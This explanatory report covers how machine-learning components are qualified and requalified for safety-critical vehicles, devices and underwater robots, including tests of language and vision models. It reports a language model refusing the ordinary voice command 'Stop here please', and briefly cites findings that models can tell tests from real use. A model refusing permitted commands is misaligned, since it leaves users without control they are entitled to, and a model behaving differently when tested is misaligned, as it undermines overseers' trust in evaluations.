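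Like Pai's formula, the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 this way, these vehicles alone add 0.001 to the probability of a dangerous approach, ten times the published total.

The case study also leaves unknown the contribution of hazards that nobody has included. Salay and colleagues suggest using an American list of crash types that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. But that list describes crashes by human drivers, and a detector that mistakes a reflection for an open road may cause a type of crash that human drivers rarely have. The missing 0.6 per cent is therefore not a safe estimate of the omitted hazards' contribution.

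### UL 4600 together with ISO/TS 5083

Another way to compensate for the limits of UL 4600 is to combine it with a standard that covers design and testing in more detail. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, SAE paper, April 2026) proposes using ISO/TS 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600 would provide the structure of claims, arguments and evidence for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the development process. ISO/TS 5083 would add whole-system principles, risk criteria, validation metrics, layered verification and monitoring after release.

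The combination makes sense because a developer needs risk criteria, which UL 4600 doesn't supply. It also fits with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which Mudunuri and colleagues consider insufficient on their own for driving systems at Level 3 and above. But the shuttle company can't tell from criteria for the whole vehicle how many wheelchair users its detector is allowed to miss. It would still need something like ISCaP to connect the two, and enough test data to support that connection.

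Mudunuri and colleagues describe the safety case in ISO/TS 5083 as "proof" of acceptable safety for particular features and environments. Koopman and Wagner's admission suggests that the evidence for a learned component usually doesn't justify such a strong word.

### Safety cases in public

Some companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Uber's self-driving division released a framework in July 2019, before the first edition of UL 4600, and allowed others to reuse it. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, said the top-level claim was that the vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a framework in 2021. Salay and colleagues found its claims too general to address individual components. One of the most detailed claims was that the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety-critical design.

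ULSE reports that safety case documents from Aurora and Waymo refer to UL 4600, and says that companies may use the standard as guidance rather than for certification. A reference to the standard therefore doesn't show that anyone has assessed the company against it. The published frameworks are good evidence that developers find the method useful for organising their work, but they provide little evidence about any particular detector, because a framework can list the right claims without the test results to support them.

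Results from the road are more informative about the vehicle as a whole. ULSE cites Waymo's 2025 figures, in which its vehicles had 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Such figures can show that a fleet is performing well where it operates, but a company doesn't have them before its first launch. Koopman and Wagner calculated that even ten million test miles without a serious incident would be a hundred times too few to show that a vehicle is as safe as a typical human driver. A company therefore has to rely much more on the safety case before launch.

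Regulators helped write the standard, and the US Department of Transportation had a seat on the panel that approved the first edition. It is less clear how far they rely on it. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska) states that the department has approved UL 4600 for road vehicles, but cites only a video for this.

European railway standards give no guidance on verifying machine learning, so Haxthausen and colleagues assessed an invented train controller against UL 4600 as a thought experiment. They kept the conventional control functions separate from those that use AI, so that existing railway standards could still cover the conventional ones. They concluded that freight and metro trains with this design could be certified, but not high-speed passenger trains, because obstacle detection is reliable only up to about 120 km/h. They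 based that limit on their knowledge of the technology, since UL 4600 contains no speed or detection rate from which they could have derived it.

A regulator of the driverless shuttle would need similar knowledge, as well as access to the safety case itself. The assessor's report alone would show how far the company had met the standard's requirements, but not that the detector's record with wheelchair users at night came from 24 images.

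## Does a qualification survive a model update or a changed environment?

A safety case or certificate describes a product as it was at the time of assessment. Requalification means repeating some or all of a qualification after the technology or its conditions of use have changed. How much a company has to repeat depends on whether a frozen model's environment has changed, the company has retrained the model, or the model keeps learning in use.

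### Which evidence goes out of date

Suppose the driverless shuttle is in service, using a network to find pedestrians in camera images and a lidar as a second sensor. If the network stays frozen, its old test results remain accurate for the test data, but they may no longer reflect its performance in service. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, distinguishes feature drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. Feature drift occurs, for example, when more pedestrians wear dark coats in winter. An example of concept drift is when a heap of blankets beside the road was nearly always rubbish, but is now often a person sleeping because a hostel has closed.

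If the company retrains the network, the old test results come from a network that is no longer on the shuttle, even though the streets have stayed the same. If the network keeps learning in use, its parameters can change between a test on Monday and a journey on Tuesday, and shuttles on different routes end up with different networks.

| Evidence | Surroundings change | Company retrains | Network keeps learning |
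|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of the shuttle | Check for new hazards | Mostly still valid | Add the hazards of learning itself |
| Timing on the processor | Still valid | Valid if the network's structure is the same | Valid if the learning doesn't slow it down |
| Miss rate in each tested condition | Valid unless the right answers have changed | Invalid | Invalid after every change |
| Overall failure rate | Invalid if the mix of conditions has changed | Invalid | Invalid after every change |
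| Share of the camera's misses that the lidar catches | Invalid if the change affects either sensor | Invalid, because the misses are different | Invalid after every change |

Salay and colleagues designed their safety case template so that retraining affects only a small part of it. The claims follow from the task, which stays the same, so the company only needs to recheck the miss rates and recalculate the risk from them.

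Continued learning is much harder to accommodate, and regulators have had little experience of it. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI medical devices then on the American market were "locked", so their algorithms could not change in use. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) offers a partial solution. Its method stores the intermediate steps of a proof that a network has a certain property, then uses them to guide further training so that the network is likely to keep that property. For example, researchers have specified ten safety properties for ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, in terms of quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels in the same way, so the method could protect only narrower properties of the shuttle's network.

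### What a certificate certifies

DNV's conventional certificates are normally valid for three to five years. When it launched its AI practices, DNV (2023) argued that such a certificate "could be invalidated with each collected data point", because AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds while mechanical systems degrade over years. It concluded that assurance should be continuous, or at least as frequent as changes to the system.

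The argument is too strong for a frozen network, because recording another image doesn't change the network's parameters. The image may reveal a kind of pedestrian that the network misses, and so undermine its certificate, but an unexpected crack can also undermine a valve's certificate.

In *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper presented in March 2026, DNV (2026) considers a one-time check insufficient because companies update their models, data shift and operating conditions vary. It calls for real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated evaluation of the risks. In its summary of the paper, DNV adds that suitable assurance methods already exist, but that companies need to combine them with MLOps, the routines software teams use to train, release and monitor models.

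A certificate under this approach could state that version 1.4 of the network met certain criteria in certain tests. That will always be true, but it doesn't show whether a passenger's journey today is safe. The certificate could instead state that the company monitors its shuttles and responds to problems. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) describes a similar idea for medical devices, where standards bodies had begun to certify an organisation's development practices instead of each piece of software. Such a certificate can last for years, but good practices don't guarantee a good model, as shown by the speech recognition models that differed only in their random seed. A certificate would be more useful if it named the version and the tested conditions, and listed the measurements that would lead to its suspension.

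### A better average with new failures

Suppose the company tests an update on recordings of 10,000 different pedestrians. The old network missed 400 of them. The new one finds 150 of those 400, but misses 50 people whom the old one found, so the total falls by 100 to 300. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the numbers that changed in each direction:

(150 − 50)² / (150 + 50) = 50

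If the two networks were equally good, a value this high would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. The new network is therefore almost certainly better on average.

But the test treats all misses alike. Suppose the 150 are mostly adults far away on the pavement, while the 50 are children half hidden by parked vans. The vans also partly hide the children from the lidar, which misses seven of them.

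| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians the camera misses | 400 | 300 |
| Pedestrians both sensors miss | 4 | 10 |

The camera misses a quarter fewer people than before, but the shuttle as a whole misses two and a half times as many.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such new errors negative flips and measures them as a share of all test cases, here 0.5 per cent. Ordinary retraining commonly causes them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together produces a better classifier but a high rate of negative flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when developers add new classes, and can affect images that the old model classified with high confidence. Counting negative flips doesn't reveal every loss. *Robustness-Congruent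 Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but is easier to fool with a small alteration.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips (correct answers that became wrong) between released versions of small language models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 3.1 percentage points, but the new model failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved. On a harder multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Lucky guesses probably explain some of these flips, since the old model had answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

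Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal, such as low confidence, that would show which answers had got worse. No single signal worked best for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the 10 per cent of inputs that looked riskiest back to the old model, and only one trial showed a clear gain in accuracy. So the shuttle company can't rely on such a signal to pick out the cases with children behind vans, and needs to include those cases in its tests.

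### Monitors for data drift

While the network is frozen, the company needs to know when the surroundings have changed enough to matter. Nobody labels the images during a journey, so many monitors compare the inputs or the network's outputs with earlier ones.

With enough images, a statistical test will detect even a trivial change in brightness. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in operation. A monitor may also miss a real change if it has too few images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, whose experiments included the emergence of COVID-19 in X-rays, found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

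*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to respond only to harmful changes. The monitor generates many plausible variants of the network's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most with the network, and records how often their answers differ. Repeating this on data like the training data gives a normal range of disagreement. In use, the monitor can raise an alarm when the disagreement exceeds 95 per cent of the normal values. If nothing has changed, about one check in 20 will give a false alarm, or two or three a year with weekly checks.

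Nguyen and colleagues prove that the monitor detects harmful shifts, but only under certain assumptions about the shift. They acknowledge that the variants mostly agree because only the last layer differs, and they add randomness to compensate. If the earlier layers don't detect a child beside a van, all the variants may still miss the child.

Better software cannot remove this limit entirely. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that unlabelled inputs, however many there are, can't be used to determine how the right answers have changed without some assumption about how the data can shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy without labels commonly assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. The blankets beside the road look the same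 as before, so the company has to pay people to check a sample of images collected in service. The sample should cover each important group separately.

### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes them as a way to collect counter-evidence from the fleet throughout a product's life. An alarm from an indicator is easier to interpret than one from a drift monitor, because engineers know which claim in the safety case is in doubt.

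Suppose the claim is that the lidar detects at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians the camera misses. Staff who review a month of recordings find 200 people the camera missed, six of whom the lidar also missed. If the claim were true, the chance of the lidar missing six or more of them would be about 2 per cent, so the company should investigate.

An automatic count based on the two sensors would have missed all six, because neither sensor detected them. The indicator therefore depends on the staff who review the recordings. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a proposal for indicators that check other indicators. Here, such an indicator could track how many recordings the staff review. The paper's own method uses operational data to update confidence in individual claims, so a safety case can lose support gradually as problems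 appear.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) found work in which monitoring leads to new evidence and another safety evaluation. Reports from practice are still rare. In medicine, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that there are few working systems for monitoring AI after release.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can also decide beforehand which changes require requalification. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes that a company must recertify its system if accuracy drops below a threshold, if the data distribution or the model's architecture changes by more than 30 per cent, or if the operating conditions change substantially. Fixed limits are easy to audit, and these are meant for systems that can do little harm. But a 30 per cent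 limit on changed results would have allowed the shuttle's update without requalification, because the update changed the outcome for only 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 2 per cent.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers propose their own limits on later changes to a device. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A 2022 law allows manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make those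 changes without a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that the plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices had a plan, and 72 per cent of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition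 must be.

One published example is Fibresolve, software that looks for signs of a lung disease in CT scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of them from the manufacturer, compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026). The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188. The versions agreed on 290 patients. These figures imply that the update corrected eight results and introduced two new errors, one of them a missed case of the disease. The paper's McNemar test found no difference, apparently because it compared how often each version reported the disease (63 times each) rather than how often each was right.

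Under the plan, the manufacturer had to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original. Always comparing with the original is an important safeguard because small losses can otherwise add up. If a rule allowed each update to be 2 points worse than the previous version, a detector's recall could fall from 98 to 88 per cent over five updates that all passed. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies that didn't control the rate of wrong approvals. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the usual statistical protection works only if the data keep the same distribution, so it may fail if the environment also changes.

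### Full or partial requalification

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists work that recurs each time a car maker updates a vehicle's software, including revalidating the software, checking for regressions and regenerating evidence. According to the paper, engineering work is the main cost of functional safety, although its cost models are not yet calibrated with industrial data.

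Invented figures for the shuttle illustrate how much time a partial requalification can save. The company originally staged 3,000 approaches to pedestrian dummies without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. Repeating this at 100 approaches a day takes 30 days, so a company that retrains every month would never finish testing. A partial requalification might take a week. The company could run the new network on its 10,000 recordings overnight, spend two days reviewing the 200 changed results, and stage 300 new approaches in three days. But those 300 approaches alone, even without a failure, would only put the bound at 1 per cent.

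To claim more, the company has to show that the original result still applies. If everything except the network is unchanged, the new shuttle can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the new network does worse:

P(new shuttle fails) ≤ P(old shuttle fails) + P(new network does worse)

If the new network did no worse on any of the 10,000 recordings, the last term would be at most 0.03 per cent, and the total at most 0.13 per cent. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, so their sum has at least 90 per cent confidence. With 50 new misses, the last term could be as high as 0.63 per cent and the total 0.73 per cent, more than seven times the original limit. This total is pessimistic, because the lidar will catch many of the people the camera misses, but the company can't assume that it still catches 99 per cent of them.

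The calculation is valid only if the recordings represent the shuttle's present surroundings and the developers haven't used them for training or for choosing between updates. Each time the developers study the failures and collect similar images, the recordings become less independent, so the company needs to replace some of them regularly.

Safety engineers interviewed for *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* wanted this kind of "delta analysis", so that a change wouldn't require a whole new safety case. The paper leaves open how often a company should renew the argument and whether that should depend on the size of the change. For a neural network, the number of changed parameters is a poor guide. The planned returns in Machine Learning TRLs give a team a stage to go back to, but the team must still work out which evidence remains valid. A new camera, a new city or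 a new class of object would justify fully requalifying the perception system, because the old recordings would no longer cover the task. For the update that misses the children, the company should keep the old network in service until it has corrected the new failures and tested the result on fresh recordings.

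## Can a general-purpose language or vision model be qualified as a component?

A company can qualify a general-purpose model for one narrow task if it fixes the model's version and instructions and tests them together. Published underwater tests don't yet support using such a model without a safeguard. A company can't qualify an open-ended assistant as a whole, because qualification requires a stated use and users can put the assistant to a new use with every question.

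### What the buyer cannot see or control

A company that trains its own detector knows which images went into it, but a general-purpose model comes from a supplier that trained it on huge collections of text and images. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that the buyer has no control over the data or the training and sees few technical details. The buyer therefore can't produce much of the evidence about data and training that AMLAS calls for, or carry out a process FMEA on steps it can't see.

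The buyer sets part of the model's function with a prompt such as "list the litter in this image". The prompt serves as part of the specification, but the model may not follow it. Feakins and colleagues repeat the criticism that such plain-text safeguards depend on the same model they are meant to restrain.

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also change it, and the buyer then has to requalify the component without knowing what changed. A company can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and keeping the same version indefinitely. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) finds that existing safety standards are not fully compatible with such models and recommends recertifying the models as they evolve.

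Feakins and colleagues tried four language models in Talk2Drive, open-source software that lets a driver control a car by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the command, and the language model chooses a script that operates the car. Each model received 30 spoken commands in a laptop test. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the other three models chose to stop. A refusal that may be a sensible safeguard in a chat window can be a hazard in a car. An obstacle detector has no such failure mode, so a team qualifying a language model would have to add refusal to the FMEA.

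GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the fastest, at 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. A car at 54 km/h travels 27 m in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. Newer models may be quicker, but a buyer who depends on a supplier's servers can't guarantee a maximum delay.

The models' choices matched Talk2Drive's keyword rules for 57 to 70 per cent of the commands. This agreement does not measure accuracy, because the rules wrongly respond to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that such failures can happen, not an estimate of how often they do.

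### Khlaaf's operating envelope

Khlaaf, who rejects FMEA for AI, argues that assessing the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" until someone states where and how people will use it. The severity and probability of a hazard both depend on the use. A wrong number in a short story does no harm, but the same mistake in a drug dose could kill someone. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

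She proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) from driving to AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessors consider which hazards could arise from combinations of five categories. One of her sample entries describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups of patients. The application is human health, the vector (the route by which harm arises) is the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The potential effect is a missed cancer in a patient whose skin is not white.

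In 2023, Khlaaf found that nobody had generalised ODDs beyond driving. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites work on ODDs for aviation and autonomous shipping, but aircraft and ships also operate in physical environments that engineers can describe.

The table applies her categories to two invented uses, a robot that collects litter from a harbour floor and an assistant that answers questions from staff on an offshore platform.

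| Category | Litter robot | Platform assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collecting litter in one harbour | Whatever the staff ask about |
| Users and agents | A trained pilot | Anyone on board, with any level of expertise |
| Vector | Camera images, the prompt, the commands to the gripper | Typed questions, uploaded files, the answers |
| Protected characteristics | Probably none | Language, health, disability and others |
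| Assets | The robot and its equipment | Confidential data, money, equipment, staff |

The robot's team can use its column to ask, for example, what happens if a camera image leads the model to label a crab as a can. The categories leave out depth and visibility, which matter a lot under water. But Khlaaf encourages developers to add their own categories, and the team could copy these two from an ordinary ODD.

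Khlaaf also insists that safety is different from doing what the user intends. A robot that collects every bottle does what its owner wants, but it does harm if an octopus is living in one. The team would need a separate safety requirement, such as checking each bottle for animals.

The envelope doesn't provide probabilities, which Khlaaf leaves out of scope. The team still has to measure how often the model is wrong within the stated conditions.

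The assistant's column is much harder to use. Suppose the company introduces the assistant to summarise maintenance logs, and a technician then asks it whether a certain valve is safe to open. The use has changed from office work to process safety within a single conversation, and the company has no equivalent of a depth gauge to detect the change reliably. The company could replace the chat window with a button that only produces summaries, then qualify the summaries. If it keeps the chat window, it would have to assess every kind of question staff might ask, so Khlaaf's argument holds for the assistant as a whole.

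Her argument applies less well to questions about what a model can do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts developers of general models, who analyse risk through levels of capability, with safety engineers, who assess it in the context of use. A developer doesn't need to know who will ask for working attack software to test whether a model can write it. The platform's owner couldn't learn from the result how often the model gives wrong advice about valves.

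Trials of the assistant also provide weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. How much this weakens the evidence is uncertain, because *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which recognising a test had little effect on models' behaviour.

### Four models look for litter

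Two 2026 studies with a co-author from DNV tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in words. The first, *Assessing Vision–Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, February 2026), compared four open models of about 7 billion parameters each: InstructBLIP, DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. It used 7,212 images from the TrashCan collection and 8,610 from the SeaClear collection, and did not train the models further.

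One fixed prompt told each model to list the animals, vegetation, objects and trash in the image. The researchers then checked whether the model had named the right categories. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the average score over the two collections. The last column shows the score a program would get if it ignored the image and always reported all four categories. This column is not from the study.

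| Category | BLIP | DeepSeek | LLaVA | Qwen | Always reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Objects | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Animals | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Vegetation | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| All four together | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The imaginary program never misses a category, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share p of images that contain the category, which gives F1 = 2p / (1 + p). Trash appears in 67 per cent of the TrashCan images and 77 per cent of the SeaClear images, so the program's F1 for trash is 0.80 on TrashCan and 0.87 on SeaClear.

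A program that doesn't use the image scores higher than BLIP on both trash and objects. This undermines Yousaf and colleagues' view that BLIP's scores are acceptable for tasks limited to those categories. F1 is a poor measure when most images contain the category being scored. The company would need to know how much litter the model misses and how often it reports litter where there is none. It would also have to test whether the model can locate the litter, since the study scored only whether each category was present.

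The models' confidence was also an unreliable guide. LLaVA had the lowest overall score but the highest average confidence, 0.88, so a robot that called its pilot only when LLaVA's confidence was low would rarely call. The gap between confidence and measured performance averaged 0.58 for LLaVA and 0.25 for BLIP, the best of the four.

Two other weaknesses come from using a general model. The prompt is part of the specification, but it doesn't make clear what counts as litter. The example answer published with it lists a plastic bottle under objects instead of trash, although a litter robot should presumably collect the bottle. TrashCan has also been public since 2020, so a buyer who can't inspect the training data can't rule out that it included some of the test images, which would make the scores too favourable.

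Yousaf and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet suitable for direct, standalone use in industrial underwater robots. They recommend using them in a supporting role, for example when the robot's ordinary detector is uncertain or can't classify an object. They expect that some further training on underwater images would improve the results.

### Small changes to 30 images

The second study, published in September, examined whether a model gives consistent answers. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) took 30 SeaClear images that BLIP had classified correctly, altered them slightly, and gave them to BLIP and another open model, CLIP. In metamorphic testing, engineers change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, so a changed answer reveals a failure even without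 a labelled image.

The six kinds of change included rotating the image by up to 5 degrees, scaling it by up to 30 per cent and shifting it sideways by up to 3 per cent. BLIP failed if its count in any category changed. CLIP outputs confidence instead of counts, so it failed if its confidence in any category moved by a set number of percentage points. The researchers applied changes at random and also used a search program, MetaVLM, to look for the smallest changes with the largest effect.

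| Changes to the image | BLIP: a count changes | CLIP: 1 point or more | CLIP: 3 points or more | CLIP: 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 37.8% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| All six, at random | 58.8% | 91.7% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| One, found by search | 92.8% | 73.3% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Two, found by search | 88.1% | 97.7% | 39.8% | 4.6% |

The search results show how easily an engineer can find failures, not how often they would occur at sea. The random results are closer to an error rate, but the study used only 30 images, and the changes don't follow the measured motion of a real robot.

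Some of the failures may also be correct answers, because enlarging an image can push an object out of the frame, and the count should then fall. Scaling alone accounted for 38 per cent of the failures that the search found in BLIP. Other failures may not matter, since a robot that collects one bottle at a time can work equally well with a count of 21 or 22.

Yousaf and colleagues conclude that perception built on these models is sensitive to minor changes in the input and needs testing beyond standard benchmarks. They also judge BLIP less reliable than CLIP, but this comparison is weak because they used different failure criteria for the two models. A company could keep the method but count as failures only the changes in the model's answer that affect the robot's actions, such as an animal no longer being mentioned. It could set the size of each input change from recordings of how the robot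 rolls and drifts.

### Readiness levels for prompts

Both studies used the same prompt throughout, so they don't show how much of the error came from its wording. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, published in March 2026, proposes a way to manage the prompt as part of the component. It adapts the nine technology readiness levels to a "prompt asset", which includes the wording, the model it is for, the settings, the tests and the known limits.

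At levels 1 to 3, a team defines the task, structures the prompt and tries it on a sample. At levels 4 to 6, it measures the results against reference answers, reduces variation between runs, and tests the prompt with typos and degraded inputs. At levels 7 to 9, it tests the prompt against deliberate attacks and checks legal compliance, then integrates the prompt with other software, and finally monitors it in use.

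The team also scores the prompt from 0 to 100 on reliability, robustness, safety and compliance, traceability, and efficiency. To reach a level, the prompt needs a minimum overall score and a minimum on each of the five. In the paper's example, a prompt scores 78, 83, 62, 70 and 55, in that order, with an overall score of 68. Level 4 requires 65 overall and at least 60, 60, 60, 50 and 40 on the five. If the safety and compliance score fell from 62 to 58, the prompt would lose level 4, even though an equally weighted average would drop by less than one point.

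No published evidence supports the scale. The paper reports no trial or case study, its scores are illustrative, and it leaves open how to set the thresholds and what to do when the model changes. Until somebody specifies which tests produce a safety score of 62, two teams could give the same prompt different levels. The scale could still help the litter company record which prompt it tested with which model, but it doesn't cover the model itself or the whole robot.

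### Checking the model's answers

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a general model as an assistant whose outputs other components check wherever possible. An interface contract states the conditions under which the model should work and the form of its answers, including "unknown" when it can't determine an answer. The design also includes a runtime monitor and a simpler, verified controller as a backup. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the design on a working system.

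On the litter robot, the model could flag a shape as a possible plastic bag, and the pilot could confirm it before the gripper closes. The company could also limit the gripper's force so that an animal can escape, and qualify that limit with ordinary mechanical tests. Neither measure helps when the model misses a bag, but the robot can come back for it later. The inspection vehicle, however, has to detect a rope 3 m ahead before reaching it, so a general model in its obstacle detector would have to meet the same target for missed ropes as any other network.
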